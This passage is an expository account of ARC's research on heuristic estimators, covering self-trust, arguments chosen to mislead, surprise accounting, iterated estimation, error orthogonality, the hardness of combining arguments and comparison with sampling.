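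An estimator might still be able to trust its own future conclusions. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if it learned that a convincing argument for a claim exists, it could treat this as a reason to believe the claim, even without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out, because the estimator need not assign a high probability to "if a convincing argument exists, the claim is true". For example, the standard axioms of set theory prove that every finite subset of them has a proof of consistency. From this, an estimator with this kind of trust might infer that the whole system is almost certainly consistent, and withdraw that conclusion if it found a contradiction. The idea remains speculative because nobody has an estimator to test it on.

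### Arguments chosen to mislead

Someone can mislead an estimator without saying anything false by supplying only the arguments that push the estimate one way. In the twin-prime example, mentioning only divisibility by 2 leaves the estimate at 12,490, while mentioning every prime except 2 leaves it at about 4,120. The condition on order doesn't prevent this, because the error comes from missing arguments.

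Estimates of sums are even easier to manipulate. Suppose a sum has 50 terms equal to +1 and 50 equal to −1, and the estimator assumes 0 for any term it has not seen. A source can move the estimate to 50 by showing only the positive terms, or to −50 by showing only the negative ones. An agent that updates by conditioning could, in principle, allow for how the source chose the terms, as the contestant in the Monty Hall problem must. An estimator has no probabilities for what a source might show it, so it would have to detect the selection some other way.

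An estimator can limit the harm from selected evidence by not generalising from it. Suppose a sum has a million terms, and someone shows the estimator that a thousand of them equal 7, where it had assumed 0. Its estimate rises by 7,000 if it changes only those terms, but to about 7 million if it treats them as a representative sample, which is badly wrong if someone picked them for their size. Christiano and colleagues call the smaller change deductive and the larger one inductive, and they are mainly interested in deductive estimators. But being deductive protects an estimator little against arguments about structure, since the remark about divisibility by 2 is deductive and doubles the whole estimate.

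As a test, they also propose that a well-supported estimate should have some argument that keeps the estimator close to the right value whatever other arguments anyone adds. Once the estimator has the full calculation for all the small primes, for instance, repeating the argument about divisibility by 2 should not change the estimate. An argument that still moved the estimate much would be either a major discovery in number theory or evidence of a fault in the estimator. The stabilising argument protects the estimator only if someone supplies it, and for a sum with no pattern it may be as long as the sum itself.

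*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) suggests another partial defence, which Hilton calls surprise accounting. Each computation in an argument counts against its score, so an argument scores well only if what it explains outweighs the computations it presents. Suppose a circuit has 20 yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 for all 1,048,576 combinations. If each output had an even chance of being 1, this would be as unlikely as about a million coin tosses all landing heads. Checking every combination proves that the output is always 1, but it explains nothing, because it takes about a million steps that each seem to come out right by luck. A short proof from the circuit's design would score far better. A list of 50 hand-picked terms would score badly for the same reason as the exhaustive check. Surprise accounting would help people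 search for good arguments to give an estimator, but it would not stop a bad argument from distorting the estimates.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu ask that whenever an argument makes a true statement look almost impossible, some further argument should make it plausible again. They do not require estimates to converge, whereas a logical inductor's prices do. For certain statements about the estimator itself, they expect arguments and counterarguments to continue forever. An estimator could satisfy this condition trivially by always adopting the conclusion of the longest argument it has seen, so the condition is useful only in combination with others.

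### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

The 2024 paper starts from the idea that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no information about the digits, the expected value of each is 4.5, so the estimate of Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. After all 20 proofs, the estimate is the exact answer, 78.

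Before seeing the first proof, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90. The general condition, iterated estimation, is that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever the arguments in Π′ are among those in Π. It is the counterpart of conservation of expected evidence, and of a logical inductor's "no expected net update". The outer estimate must not use the extra arguments in Π, even though they appear in the question, because the estimator's task is to give its best guess from Π′ alone.

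Iterated estimation does not catch every predictable error. Suppose an estimator responds to each proof by moving only half as far as it should. After learning that the first digit is 9, it raises its estimate of Y from 90 to 92.25 instead of 94.5. Before the proof, it still expects its next estimate to be 90, because the upward and downward moves cancel out. But afterwards its estimate is too low whenever the digit was high, and too high whenever the digit was low. A stronger condition, error orthogonality, rules this out. It requires that

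G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

for every quantity X, whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π. In other words, no estimate based on arguments the estimator has already considered should help it predict its error about Y.

Christiano and colleagues find both conditions attractive but hard to use. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation with a trick, repeating its present estimate whenever someone asked what it would estimate after more arguments. The conditions also concern the estimator's predictions about its own output, so they reveal little about what it should estimate for simple questions. If such tricks are available, it is not known whether the conditions rule out anything that linearity and respect for proofs allow.

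### The difficulty of combining arguments

The paper avoids these difficulties by replacing the estimator's own estimate of its errors with their actual average over a chosen family of problems. An estimator is accurate with respect to X if its error multiplied by X averages to zero, so adding a multiple of X to the estimate would not reduce the average squared error. Linear regression, the standard statistical method for weighting predictors, always produces such an estimator, so it seems a natural way to combine arguments.

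The weights are hard to find. One test problem is to find the average product of several related, normally distributed quantities. The answer is a sum over all the ways of dividing the quantities into pairs. Four quantities have 3 pairings, but 20 have 654,729,075. One argument might include the contributions of some pairings, and another might include those of others.

To combine two such totals, the estimator has to account for how much the two arguments overlap. Suppose there are three pairings, and each argument covers two of them. If the arguments share one pairing, the best estimate is 2/3 of the sum of their totals. In larger problems, two arguments of equal size should each get a weight of 1 if they share nothing, and 1/2 if they are identical. The paper proves that calculating the overlap is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a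 logic puzzle, for which no fast method is known. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no fast way of combining the arguments is accurate.

The paper gives an approximation algorithm that estimates the overlaps by sampling and then applies regression. It is fast unless some of the arguments are nearly redundant. For example, it can take exponentially long if two arguments cover enormous sets of pairings that differ by only one pairing. It is an open question whether a fast approximate method exists for all cases.

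A second test problem casts doubt on accuracy as the standard for judging estimates. Suppose a table records which of n workers can do which of n jobs, with a 1 for yes and a 0 for no. The number of ways to give every worker a different job is the table's permanent, which is very hard to compute for large tables. We can estimate it from the row totals, the column totals or the grand total, each time presuming that the rest is independent. Regression over tables of random numbers gives an accurate way to combine the three estimates. But for a three-by-three table with a single 1, the combined estimate is a negative number of assignments.

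A more sensible combination multiplies the row estimate by the column estimate and divides by the grand-total estimate. The grand-total estimate ignores that the workers must be different and that the jobs must be different, and the row and column estimates each correct one of these omissions. The result is never negative for such tables, but Christiano and colleagues know of no natural family of tables over which it is accurate in the paper's sense. They also object that the choice of family is arbitrary. They conclude that accuracy cannot replace the two conditions on self-prediction, and they have no satisfactory alternative.

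### Estimates that compete with sampling

In its later work, ARC judges estimators by comparing them with random sampling. Sampling works poorly for very rare events, because telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples. An argument from the structure of a circuit can sometimes distinguish them quickly. ARC cares about this because a neural network might behave very badly on rare inputs that no feasible test would find. In 2025 Neyman and others conjectured that estimating from a system's structure can always match or beat any other estimation procedure.

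*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) supports this in one setting. It gives a method for estimating the average output of wide, untrained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network, with random weights. The method uses no samples and is substantially more efficient than sampling, both in theory and in experiments. The Alignment Research Center also reports fairly general methods that are competitive with sampling on problems about the averages of random products.

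Comparing an estimator with sampling does not depend on the estimator's own estimate of its output, so it avoids the trick that satisfies iterated estimation. But the result for untrained networks again concerns a chosen family of problems, which was one of the objections to accuracy in 2024. Trained networks contain structure that random ones lack, and an estimator would need arguments describing that structure. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the plan, describes the hope of detecting this structure as training adds it and turning it into advice for the estimator. If the monitoring missed an important relationship, the estimator would wrongly presume independence, as it does for the primality of consecutive numbers until it receives the argument that one of them is even.
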